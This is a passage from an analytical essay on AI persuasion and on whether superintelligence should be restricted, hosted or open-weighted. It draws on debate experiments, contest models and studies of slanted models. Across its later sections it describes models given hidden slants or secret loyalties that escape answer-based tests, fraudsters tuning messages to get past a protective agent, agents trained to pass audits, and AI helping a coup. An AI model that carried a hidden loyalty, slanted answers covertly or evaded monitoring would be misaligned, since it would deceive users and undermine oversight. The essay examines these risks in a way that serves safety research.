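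Evolution also worked within limits that don't apply to computers. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and get its energy from food, and a human persuader can only be in one place at a time. Even if the best human persuaders are close to the best that biology could build, they may not be close to the best possible.

### The reply that a slight edge is enough

Even if the ceiling is low, a system may not need to be far above people to have a large effect. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* responds to a friend's objection that societies adapt to new tricks and push back, whereas a computer can be secure one minute and hacked the next. It points out that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took power with merely human abilities, and argues that an AI could choose many ambitious people to help, drop those who failed, and wait for a crisis.

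The examples from history are weaker evidence than they look, because we remember the few who succeeded. Perhaps thousands of equally gifted and ruthless people failed, and a method that works once in thousands of attempts isn't reliable.

With enough copies, though, even an unreliable method can succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 attempts and 95% with 300. But attempts by copies of one system are unlikely to be independent. The copies may all make the same mistake, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did, and one exposed attempt can put everyone on guard. If all 100 attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of any success is still 1%.

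A system could gain an edge by coordinating people, even without better arguments. Another commenter on the essay imagines a likeable but not especially clever AI that brings together talented people who would otherwise never have worked together. They would trust the AI and, through it, each other. Many human leaders do something similar, but none can keep up a private conversation with every follower.

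The reply is most convincing when applied to learning. Suppose a canvasser compares two versions of an appeal over a career of 10,000 conversations. With the same noise as before, she could reliably detect a difference only if it was at least about 1.4 percentage points. A company that compared them over a million conversations could detect a difference of 0.14 points. If it found 20 such improvements and they added up, its system would become 2.8 points more persuasive, even if no single change was large enough for any human to notice. The company would still need to measure the result each time, which is easy for purchases and clicks but hard for lasting beliefs.

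Small short-term advantages can also build into long-term ones, which would weaken Barak and Edelman's conclusion. A business that grows 1% more each week than it otherwise would is 68% larger after a year than it would have been, without anyone needing a year-long plan. But this requires the advantage to accumulate, and money accumulates more readily than changes in opinion, which mostly fade after a single conversation. Rivals with similar systems could also win back some of the gains.

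### Observations that would favour each side

These arguments make different predictions, so researchers could test many of them before a superintelligence exists:

| What to measure | Evidence for a low ceiling | Evidence for much more room |
|---|---|---|
| Each new model's lead over the same expert persuaders | It levels off | It keeps growing, and more of the effect lasts |
| Accuracy at predicting one person's reactions | It stops improving while mathematics keeps improving | It rises with each model |
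| AI's advantage over simple forecasting rules | It disappears for events a year away | It remains for events several years away |
| Companies run by AI compared with companies run by people with AI advisers | They do equally well | The AI-run companies pull further ahead each year |
| The authors' grades for AI answers to unpublished research questions | They stay low | They reach the standard for publication |

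The results would be evidence about different abilities. If research papers written by AI began to be accepted, this would be good evidence that progress had spread beyond checkable answers, but poor evidence that AI could win an election. Comparing companies would test strategy most directly, but it would take the longest because luck can hide a real difference for years.

We would probably learn most about persuasion from the test with individuals. Researchers could ask a model to predict how each of several thousand people will respond to an argument, then present the argument to those people twice, a week apart. If people often respond differently the second time, part of their behaviour is unpredictable to anyone who knows only what the model knows. If they respond consistently and the model still predicts them badly, a more capable system has room to do better.

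The most effective brainwashing that humans have managed could also provide evidence. AI Impacts suggests studying it, but has not yet done so. Captors can control a prisoner's sleep, food and company for months, which no chatbot can. If they still rarely changed prisoners' beliefs for long after release, it would be harder to believe that a superintelligence could change beliefs lastingly with words alone.

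## Working out what happens when every side has the same advocate

The influence a very persuasive system could have also depends on whether anyone is arguing against it. In most of the persuasion experiments, participants heard only one side. Supporters of wide distribution expect that people with systems of their own would usually hear the other side too.

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg argues that the best path is to give superintelligence to everyone, because people with competing interests check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money. He applies the same reasoning to business and computer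 security. A single company with superintelligence would outcompete all the others, and a single hacker with it could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, markets would be livelier and systems safer.

Much of the reaction concerned Zuckerberg's motives. The Week's *Meta* quotes critics who mocked the head of a $1.5 trillion company for presenting himself as an opponent of corporate power, and one supporter, Adam Thierer, who welcomed an alternative to "doom and gloom". But an argument that suits Meta could still be right. Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, raises a more serious objection in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He argues that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power, when developers can't yet reliably control the systems themselves. He compares superintelligence to the dragons in a television drama, where one family's monopoly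 brought a brutal peace and two rival owners brought a ruinous civil war.

The comparison with a fictional war shows how much the lawyer example depends on its setting, although a fictional war isn't evidence. Lawyers argue before a judge who has to hear both of them, under rules that neither can change, but many other contests have no such judge.

### When an attentive judge hears both sides

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a lone prosecutor gets a rational judge to convict 60 of 100 defendants, although 30 of those 60 are innocent. Suppose one defence lawyer represents all the defendants, wants as few convictions as possible, and can also investigate.

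The defence lawyer's best reply is to prove that one of the 60 is guilty. He loses that case, but only 29 of the other 59 (about 49%) are guilty, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor can then prove that one of the 59 is innocent. That leaves 29 guilty people among 58, exactly 50%, and the judge convicts them all. Each side can keep reversing the result by revealing one more fact, until the judge knows who is guilty and convicts only those 30 people.

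*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) proves more generally that when persuaders want directly opposite things, they typically reveal the full truth between them, however many there are.

Persuaders with partly shared interests are harder to predict. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can increase or reduce what they reveal. It also identifies the condition under which competing persuaders, whatever they want, never reveal less than they would if they colluded. Roughly, each persuader must be able to produce any additional evidence without the others' help. An advocate can then add to what the judge knows but can't take away what a rival has shown.

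Many real disputes fail this condition because one side has evidence the other lacks, even if both have the same lawyer. A tenant who sues over a broken boiler may need repair records that only the landlord has. The tenant's superintelligent lawyer could ask the court to order their release, but it couldn't reveal records it had never seen.

Wu and Ye, in a paper also called *Competition in Persuasion*, tested the theory on people in a laboratory game. Two competing persuaders revealed more in total than one did alone, as the theory suggests. But the theory also assumes that the judge draws the right conclusion from everything she hears, which real judges may not do.

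### Experiments on AI debate

Researchers have tested debate between AI systems because it might help people supervise systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The AI debaters could read and quote the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran a similar comparison with claims about COVID-19, on which the judges already had strong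 views. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides.

| Experiment | Accuracy without AI | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% (adviser group), 63.2% (debate group) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
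| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% (adviser group), 41.3% (debate group) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate beat the single adviser each time, but the most recent result is less impressive than it looks. The debate group in the study by Carro and colleagues improved by 16 percentage points, but it had started 10 points below the adviser group. The final scores were only about 9 points apart, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The judges in the 2024 experiment probably did much better because they could rely on the quotations.

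That early experiment also provides the best direct support for Zuckerberg's view. Khan and colleagues made some systems more persuasive by having them write several drafts and choose the most convincing. When the lone adviser became more persuasive, judges made more mistakes. When both debaters became more persuasive, judges made fewer, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more. The judges were AI models, not people, but the result fits the lawyer example.

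Judges who begin with the right answer are also less likely to be talked out of it when there are two advocates. In the COVID-19 study, about half of the judges who started out right changed their minds when a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer. Among judges who started out right but with little confidence, 41% ended up wrong after talking to an adviser, compared with 12% after a debate.

### How debate misleads judges

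Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) tried to mislead judges without inventing any facts. They had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and choose the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved 8.6% of verdicts to that side, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of judges could say which side had used a trick, and those who could were less likely to choose that side.

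The researchers kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. They also never let both sides use tricks in the same debate, which is what would happen if everyone had the same unscrupulous advocate. The effects might cancel out, or the judge might become more confused.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same order throughout, so two of the stories may have been easier. If speaking order matters this much, equal advocates would not guarantee a fair trial, because one of them has to go first. Researchers could test whether order is the cause by swapping it within each story.

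Two copies of the same system may not argue opposing sides equally well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that a model argues better for the side it favours. If millions of litigants used one model, its leanings would tilt similar cases in the same direction, whereas a biased human lawyer affects only their own clients.

The judge could also fall too far behind the advocates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four methods of supervising a stronger system. For a given difference in skill, debate worked best of the four, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. Debate between superintelligences might therefore be better than advice from one and still leave people wrong much of the time.

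### When both sides want the same prize

A judge at least wants the right answer. In many contests, such as competition for a government contract, two sides spend money to win something only one can have. Economists often study these contests with Gordon Tullock's model, known as the Tullock contest.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, and each side's chance of winning is its share of all the argument produced. If one side writes *x* pages and the other writes *y*, the first wins with probability *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*). Each page costs *c*. The first side should keep writing until another page adds only *c* to its expected winnings, which happens when 100*y* ÷ (*x* + *y*)² = *c*. If the two sides are equal, *x* equals *y*, so each writes 25 ÷ *c* pages and spends 25, whatever a page costs.

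| | Pages written | Spending | Chances of winning | Pages to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each page costs both sides 1 | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 50% and 50% | 50 |
| The cost halves for both | 50 and 50 | 25 and 25 | 50% and 50% | 100 |
| The cost halves for one | 44 and 22 | 22 and 22 | 67% and 33% | 67 |

If only one side gets the cheaper advocate, that side writes twice as much as its rival and wins two-thirds of the time. Giving the advocate to both sides makes the contest even again, so Zuckerberg is right about fairness. But neither side saves any money, and the audience has twice as much to read. If pages became 100 times cheaper, the audience would have 5,000 pages to read.

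The model also supports his claim about the merits. Suppose one side has the better case, so each of its pages counts double. If both sides have the same cost per page, that side wins two-thirds of the time. If only the weaker side's cost halves, the weaker side writes twice as many pages and the odds become even. When both sides have the advocate, the side with the better case again wins two-thirds of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise warn that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals with stronger cases.

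However, equal prices do not help much if one side is poor. Suppose it can spend only 5. At a price of 1 per page, its richer rival does best by spending about 17 and wins 78% of the time. If the price halves for both, each side writes twice as many pages and the richer one still wins 78% of the time. Zuckerberg proposes free access for billions of people, with an auction for those who want more computing power. Daly, in a blog post also titled *The Future is for Everyone*, objects that an auction gives the most to whoever can pay, and that an assistant for planning recipes is very different from the computing power needed to fight a major lawsuit.

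A page limit changes this. If neither side may submit more than 10 pages, a poor side that can afford only 5 at the old price wins a third of the time. At half the price, it can afford all 10, and the odds are even. Two richer rivals would also benefit from the limit, because each would spend 5 instead of 25. Lower prices save money only when something, such as a page limit, stops people from spending the savings on more pages.

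Limits on length and speed also reduce the advantage of the side with the better machine. The AI that beat expert debaters lost its lead when researchers made it argue at human length and speed. But a limit on length does not make the arguments honest, and a superintelligence might make much better use of 10 pages than present systems do.

The model leaves out any benefit from the argument itself. When two companies compete for a contract, the loser's effort may still be useful if it went into designing a better bridge, but probably not if it went into writing a longer bid.

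### Floods of argument

Workplace complaints already show signs of this growth. In *AI #156 Part 2*, thezvi quotes Emma Jacobs's report on Anna Bond, an employment lawyer at Lewis Silkin. Bond used to receive grievances about as long as an email, but now some run to about 30 pages, often going back over old issues. She suspects that employees are using AI. One lawyer's impression can't establish how common this is or whether longer complaints succeed more often. But at two minutes a page, a 30-page complaint takes someone at the company an hour to read, instead of a few minutes.

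Court filings that contain errors create a similar problem. In 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Their opponents and the court had to search for cases that did not exist. It takes seconds to invent a citation and much longer to show that it is false, so a bad filing can make work for the opponents and the court even when the side that filed it gains nothing.

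Floods of public comments began before language models. In 2017, American regulators received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, and one student used software to submit about 7.7 million against it. The two floods were nearly the same size, much as the model predicts for equal rivals, and regulators could learn almost nothing from them about what the public wanted. Many of those comments shared the same wording, but a language model can word each one differently, which makes the fakes harder to find.

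thezvi is fairly relaxed about long complaints, because a company can use AI to turn 30 pages back into a paragraph and then ask questions about the rest. This would solve much of the problem if the summaries were reliable. But an employer that misses a genuine report of harassment on page 23 is still responsible for it. Someone also has to decide what the summary should leave out, and a writer who knows that a machine will read the complaint first can write for the machine.

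He worries more about what he calls magic words, which oblige an institution to act. He quotes Patrick McKenzie, who gives the example of a customer who reports a payment error and mentions "Reg E", the American rule that covers such errors. McKenzie estimates that the bank then has to spend about $200. The total cost has stayed down because few customers know the phrase, but an assistant could tell all of them. If 10,000 complaints a year became 200,000, the cost would rise from $2 million to $40 million.

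Some of that increase would be useful, because it would come from people who had lost money and never knew they could get it back. A bank that rejected complaints for sounding machine-written would punish those people along with the dishonest ones. It would be better to make valid complaints cheaper to investigate, perhaps with AI, and to penalise people who knowingly make false ones.

### When nobody is there to argue back

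A fraudster's target doesn't know that there are two sides, and so has no reason to call an advocate. In the contest with expert persuaders, nobody argued against the AI, and 48% of the participants who began by opposing its position ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for human persuaders. The arguments were about public policy, so we can't use these figures to predict how many people would hand over their savings, but they do show that an unopposed persuader can sometimes change many people's minds in a quarter of an hour.

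Zuckerberg's answer to misuse is that the people who protect society must always have more resources than those who attack it, and that the police and armed forces will have more computing power. This may help investigators find a fraudster afterwards, but during the phone call, one frightened person faces the fraudster's system without help from police computers.

An adult can choose an agent and dismiss it, but a parent or school will usually choose a child's agent. The child may not understand what the agent is for, and the parent may not see what it says. Meta's history is a reason for caution. According to Platformer, New Mexico has declared the company a public nuisance over the dangers its platforms pose to children. Those dangers persisted even though the platforms had plenty of competitors.

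For lonely people, competition could make things worse. Suppose two companies offer companion chatbots, and each earns more when its users talk for longer. A user who tries both will hear two persuaders, but neither company has any reason to make its chatbot suggest an evening with friends. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer brought out the truth because they wanted opposite verdicts, whereas these companies both want the user to keep talking, even though they compete for his money.

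### Personal agents as a defence

Everyone could have help resisting persuasion if their own agent followed their conversations. Zuckerberg expects people to have agents that understand their goals and work for them day and night. Such an agent could warn someone that a caller's story resembles a known fraud, find the facts a salesperson left out, or point out that an AI companion always acts sad when its user tries to leave.

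Warnings are hard to get right because most messages are honest. Suppose one message in a thousand is fraudulent, and an agent flags 99% of frauds and 1% of honest messages. Among 100,000 messages, it would catch 99 of the 100 frauds but also flag 999 honest ones. About 91% of its warnings would be false, and many users would start to ignore them. The agent could warn only about large payments, where a false alarm is worth the trouble, but it would then miss slower kinds of manipulation.

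Wide distribution also lets a fraudster test a message on the same agent his target uses and rewrite it until the agent raises no warning. If one agent protects a hundred million people, a message that gets past it once may get past it for all of them. Using several different agents would make this harder.

Some evidence suggests that using different models helps. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. When the judges were different models, discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell slightly, from 51% to 48%, though this could have been chance. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. A second opinion from another company's model is therefore probably more useful than six more from copies of the first.

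A cheap agent might also be a poor defence against an expensive persuader. In the same study, GPT-5.2 became more accurate after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72% to 48%. If people with free agents get something like Gemma while fraudsters pay for the best models, an agent could give its user false confidence.

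Someone therefore has to check the agent, and users' trust doesn't show that it serves them well. Zuckerberg argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, developers will have solved the problem of making agents serve their users. But in Anthropic's experimental market, people whose weaker agents got them worse prices rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did. Although users can notice when an agent forgets an appointment, they can't easily tell when it hasn't mentioned a better offer.

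Zuckerberg also wants a private mode in which even Meta can't see what the agent and its user say. This would protect people from spying and give them good reason to be frank, but it would also stop the company from noticing that fraudsters had found a way past the agent. Outside testers could look for such weaknesses without reading anyone's messages. They could open ordinary accounts, send the agents staged frauds and one-sided offers, and publish how often each company's agent warned its user. The tests would have to change constantly, or developers would train their agents to pass them. The tests would also need to include offers that benefit the agent's own developer, because the agent may judge those more leniently.

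### What cheap advocacy could do for people who have none

Equal access would probably do the most good where one side currently has no advocate. A tenant facing eviction may lose because she missed a deadline or did not know she could object. A competent assistant could help her file the right form on time, even if the landlord had a better assistant. Unlike the extra pages in the Tullock contest, this benefit doesn't cancel out when both sides have it, because it depends on her meeting the requirement rather than writing more than the landlord's lawyer.

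If a tenant's dispute with her landlord depends on argument, the debate experiments suggest that she would gain from an advocate as good as the landlord's, especially when the evidence is easy to check. She would gain less if the landlord could buy 50 times as much computing power and the court set no limits. Courts could make cheap advocacy more valuable to poor litigants by keeping filings short and requiring each side to disclose its records.

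Small charities are in a similar position, because few of them can afford professional fundraisers. In the donation experiment, Claude raised about three times as much per conversation as professional canvassers did, so for text conversations, a charity with one employee could have a fundraiser at least as good as a large charity's. Whether this would help charities overall depends on where the money comes from. People in that experiment gave money they would otherwise have kept, but nobody checked whether they gave less to other causes afterwards. If total giving stays the same, a thousand charities with equally persuasive systems would mostly take donations from one another and send people more appeals. Even then, small charities with good projects might get a fairer share.

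A system can also help people without taking a side. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. Group members write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafts several statements that the group might accept, predicts how each member would rank them, and selects one with broad support. Members criticise it, and the system revises it. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those that human mediators wrote.

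A mediator looks for an outcome that both sides would choose over continuing to fight, while two advocates each try to win more of a fixed prize for their own client. Mediation also gives the group less to read, because it receives one short statement instead of a long case from every member. But a mediator can help only as far as the members' interests overlap, and no wording will let two people who want the same house both live in it.

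A group can also agree on a wrong answer. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three AI judges to reach a consensus, the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Groups of people did best when they read a debate and then voted separately. Their accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, and group discussion added no measurable improvement. A town deciding how to use an empty building might do well with a mediator, because the answer depends on what people want. To decide whether the building contains asbestos, the town would do better to hear both sides, check the evidence and vote without discussing it first.

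## Comparing three ways of distributing the systems

In the contests between equal advocates, each side's system was assumed to work faithfully for that side. That depends on who runs the system and who can change it. A superintelligence could stay with a few institutions, such as its developer, the government and some approved companies. The developer could instead offer hosted access to nearly everyone, as Meta proposes, or publish the weights.

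We can compare these arrangements by asking who can persuade whom, who can change what a system argues for, and who can run the same model with more computing power. We also need to know who can detect misuse and what anyone can withdraw after harm occurs. Hosted access looks the fairest, so it is a useful example of how a contest can go wrong even when everyone has the same system.

### How a supplier can tilt an equal contest

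Suppose a country is about to vote on a tax on data centres. Both campaigns and the voters use the same hosted assistant with the same computing power. The company that runs the assistant would have to pay the tax, so it adds a hidden instruction telling every copy to attach a few more caveats to arguments for the tax.

The campaign for the tax still gets better leaflets than its staff could write. It never sees what its opponents get, so it cannot compare the two. A voter who asks an assistant to check the leaflets gets a summary with the same slant.

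If the caveats make each page for the tax 10% less effective, the opponents' chance of winning the Tullock contest with equal spending rises from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9), or about 53%. The advantage is small in one vote, but the company can use it in every dispute that affects its interests. Its side would win about 526 of 1,000 otherwise even contests. Someone who knew only the results would need about 2,800 such contests to have an 80% chance of noticing the advantage.

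The company could also forbid the assistant to argue for the tax. This rule would apply to everyone equally, but only opponents of the tax would have a superintelligent advocate. A second supplier would help because the campaign could compare answers and switch, though it would help less in this case because every supplier would have to pay the tax.

### What slanted models do to people

Experiments suggest that a model's slant can change people's views without their noticing. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which. In one experiment they formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics, and in another they divided a budget. Their opinions and budgets both moved towards the model's side, even when that went against their own party, according to the summary in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot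 Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025). Recognising the bias did little to protect them. The models differed mainly in whether they framed a question as a matter of, for instance, security or fairness, which people can't refute by checking facts.

A system may be able to persuade people without holding a conversation. Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his team had people write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, some of them with an autocomplete tool that favoured one answer. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw the tool's suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, similar to the AI's effect in the contest with expert persuaders,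 although the experiments are too different for a close comparison. About three-quarters of those who got help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

The researchers in these experiments chose the slant, but commercial models can treat two sides differently without anyone planning it. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered to discuss particular laws and movements, though either answer might seem reasonable on its own.

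GPT-5.5 scored 38% for treating the two sides alike in its rhetoric, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47%, the highest of any commercial model. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so the exact scores deserve some caution, though other leading models ranked the systems in the same order. Phan and colleagues measured the models' answers, not their effect on readers, but they cite an earlier experiment with 935 voters in which brief conversations with models reduced stated support for Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters.

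### Who can notice a slant

People are harder to persuade when they have a reason to be suspicious. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans whose views differed from the consensus among economists discussed an economic question with ChatGPT. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, which made it less persuasive. The warning may therefore have made people less likely to accept a correction that most economists would endorse. A supplier's rivals could use the same method to discredit an honest system.

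*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also found that a short warning helps. In Naaman's experiments, by contrast, a disclaimer similar to "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not help. Perhaps people discount a source they think is working against them, but not one that only makes errors. However, a supplier has little reason to warn its own users that its assistant is biased.

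Outside auditors can make comparisons that no single user can. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared the answers assistants gave to scripted users who asked the same questions and differed only in their stated political identity. Each system had its own political alignment, which could change between versions, and its answers could depend on who was asking. An audit can therefore be out of date within months, and it can also miss how a system behaves in another language. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a study in which Google's Bard declined questions about Putin in Russian but answered them in English.

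Auditors can find some slants that a supplier tries to hide. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reports a test in which a model was secretly told to let a conspiracy theory influence its answers without mentioning it. The paper's method reliably detected the change from the model's answers to general political questions. The method compares sets of answers, so it is probably better at catching a new slant than one that was there from the start.

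With open weights, auditors can test the same copy for as long as they like, because nobody else can change it. They can also fix problems by retraining it. Phan and colleagues retrained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, with about 1,000 prompts. Its score for even rhetoric rose from 21% to 62%, higher than any commercial model they tested.

Someone could use the same method to add a slant by rewarding different answers. With open weights, the power to slant a system therefore moves from one supplier to everyone who passes on an altered copy. Even correcting the slant depended on someone's idea of the middle, because Phan and colleagues rewarded answers halfway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, both written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

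### Systems loyal to one person

A system can favour a person or organisation as well as a position. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says that a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. A narrow loyalty might make the model praise a company's merger whenever a user asks about it. A model with a broad loyalty would decide for itself when and how to help the company.

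Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, warn that developers can already train open-weight models to have simple loyalties that tests based only on the models' answers fail to detect. Publishing a model's weights would let outsiders inspect its internals, but they might not know what to look for. Kwon and colleagues also cite a leading commercial model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour could have been unintended, so it does not by itself prove a secret loyalty.

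Ordinary instructions can also make a system favour one party. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models, over 5,757 trials, as advisers to a fictional company on investments that cost money now and paid off later. For each investment, only the two sentences telling the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor changed. Changing them was enough to shift the advice towards the chief executive's personal incentives. The companies and ministries that use a system can therefore bias it too, perhaps without meaning to.

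### Keeping the systems within a few institutions

The loyalty of AI systems matters most when only a few institutions have the best ones. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could help a small group seize a state. People who plan a coup have always needed many helpers, any of whom could refuse or warn others. AI workers that obeyed one leader could replace those helpers, and systems with secret loyalties could spread through an army or government that trusted them. A group with exclusive access could also plan, persuade and develop weapons better than those who might otherwise stop it.

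Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, sees ordinary governments as depending on people in the same way. Rulers have needed soldiers and police to obey them, officials to carry out their decisions, and workers to pay taxes. If machines did the fighting and administration and data centres provided the revenue, a state could keep holding elections while no longer needing most people's consent.

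Both arguments are most convincing if machines replace almost everyone. Until then, people who repair drones or guard data centres could still refuse to cooperate. The danger may therefore depend more on how much of the army and police a state automates than on how many citizens have an assistant. An excellent assistant could help people organise before a state had an autonomous police force, but it could not stop one that already existed.

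The best argument for restriction is that some people would use a superintelligence to do terrible harm. Ball accepts this, and rejects a world in which any malicious person could easily harm thousands or millions. He doubts that the most radical decentralisation is the answer, and wants a balance in which no small group can dominate the rest. But there may be no level of access that prevents both mass harm and domination, since a system powerful enough to help citizens resist a government might also help one of them attack a city.

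The case for restriction is weaker for persuasion, because people can train small open models to persuade. At the rate found in the 2025 experiments, a restricted model with 100 times the computation of an open one would be only about 3 percentage points more persuasive. Fraudsters without access to the restricted model would still have effective alternatives. But that trend comes from present models, and a superintelligence could be much further ahead.

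### Many competing systems

In *Plural AI* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that many competing systems would make people safer. He considers several closed suppliers substantially better than one, and thinks open weights would add further protection. Customers could easily switch between suppliers, he argues, because language models lack the features that tie people to an operating system. Defenders everywhere could secure their own computers without waiting for a central authority, and people could use each company's AI to check the others'.

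Naam compares AI to the printing press, which Pope Alexander VI tried to control in 1501 because it could spread "serious evils". The comparison fits open weights better than hosted access, because the owner of a press can print what he likes, whereas a hosted assistant may refuse a request. A company that answers questions for a billion people through a hosted assistant is more like a publisher.

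His argument also depends on people noticing when a system serves them badly. People with weaker agents in Anthropic's experimental market did not seem to notice, so a supplier whose system has a hidden slant may lose few customers to competitors. Users may also find it harder to switch once an assistant has learned their habits over several years. Regular published comparisons between systems would make competition work better.

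Naam says he would change his mind if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. That test could miss dangers that arise when many systems act together. A 2026 paper from RAND, an American research organisation, argues that millions of models and agents are already spreading faster than governments can track them, and together can do things no single model can. It concludes that rules covering only a few leading laboratories will miss much of the risk.

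RAND calls this network a distributed superintelligence that already exists. It doesn't meet Bostrom's definition, which excludes groups. Even so, anyone who wants to restrict the systems has to explain how to control the open models that people have already copied, and anyone who wants more competition has to explain who would respond if thousands of separately owned agents caused harm together.

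### The same model with more computing power

Two people with the same model may still get very different amounts of help from it, because more computing power can run more copies, let each copy think for longer, or produce more drafts to choose from. For persuasion, extra drafts soon stop helping much. With 100 times the computing power, a campaign could choose from 10,000 drafts instead of 100, but by the earlier estimate for a system with weak predictions, its gain over a random draft would rise only from about 0.75 percentage points to about 1.2.

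The campaign could instead hold 100 times as many conversations, if that many people would reply. It could also use the extra computing power to work through how its rivals might respond, which might matter more in a negotiation or lawsuit than in a short conversation. Having more computing power than others therefore probably adds more to a persuader's reach than to their skill, but its effect on strategy is harder to estimate.

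Cheaper computing will not close the gap by itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, estimates that the number of AI copies the world could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because available computing power was growing about 2.5-fold and efficiency about tenfold. If one person can run a single copy and a company can run a million, a year of equal growth would leave the person with 25 copies and the company with 25 million.

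Open weights do least to close this gap, because a free model is of little use to someone without the hardware to run it. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, writing for the Lowy Institute, point out that access depends on who controls the chips, energy and infrastructure. Singapore is well prepared for AI, but much of Southeast Asia has poorer connections and fewer digital skills. Hosted access could give a villager with a cheap phone the same model and computing allowance as a banker, but only if the supplier chose to ration access equally.

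MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend keeping the leading systems open to many parties and spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, to make it harder for whoever controls superintelligence to take over. But spreading these resources among governments and companies would not necessarily give households more power, and people in undemocratic countries might gain nothing. Wider access would also mean that more parties could make the new weapons MacAskill and Moorhouse warn about, so their proposal needs separate safeguards for the most dangerous uses.

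### Taking a system back

A company that provides hosted access can close a fraudster's account and correct every copy of a model on the same day, but it can't return the money his victims have already sent. A company that has published open weights can release a safer version, but the fraudster can keep the old one. With restricted access, the developer could easily cut off an institution that used the developer's computers. If an army ran a copy on its own machines, the developer might have no way to stop it.

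A company that can withdraw a system has power over the people who rely on it. The same company that closes a fraudster's account could close an opposition party's account the week before an election. Naam warns that such controls themselves risk totalitarianism. He also notes that many current attacks come from people who trick closed commercial models into ignoring their safeguards, so hosting alone does not prevent misuse. Still, a supplier that discovers the trick can block it for all its users, which no one can do for copies that people run on their own computers.

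Both ends of the range are hard to reverse. Nobody can recall published weights, and a small group with exclusive access might later refuse to share it. Hosted access from several independent suppliers leaves more room to change course, as long as no single company or government can shut off all of them.

### Giving up decisions without a seizure of power

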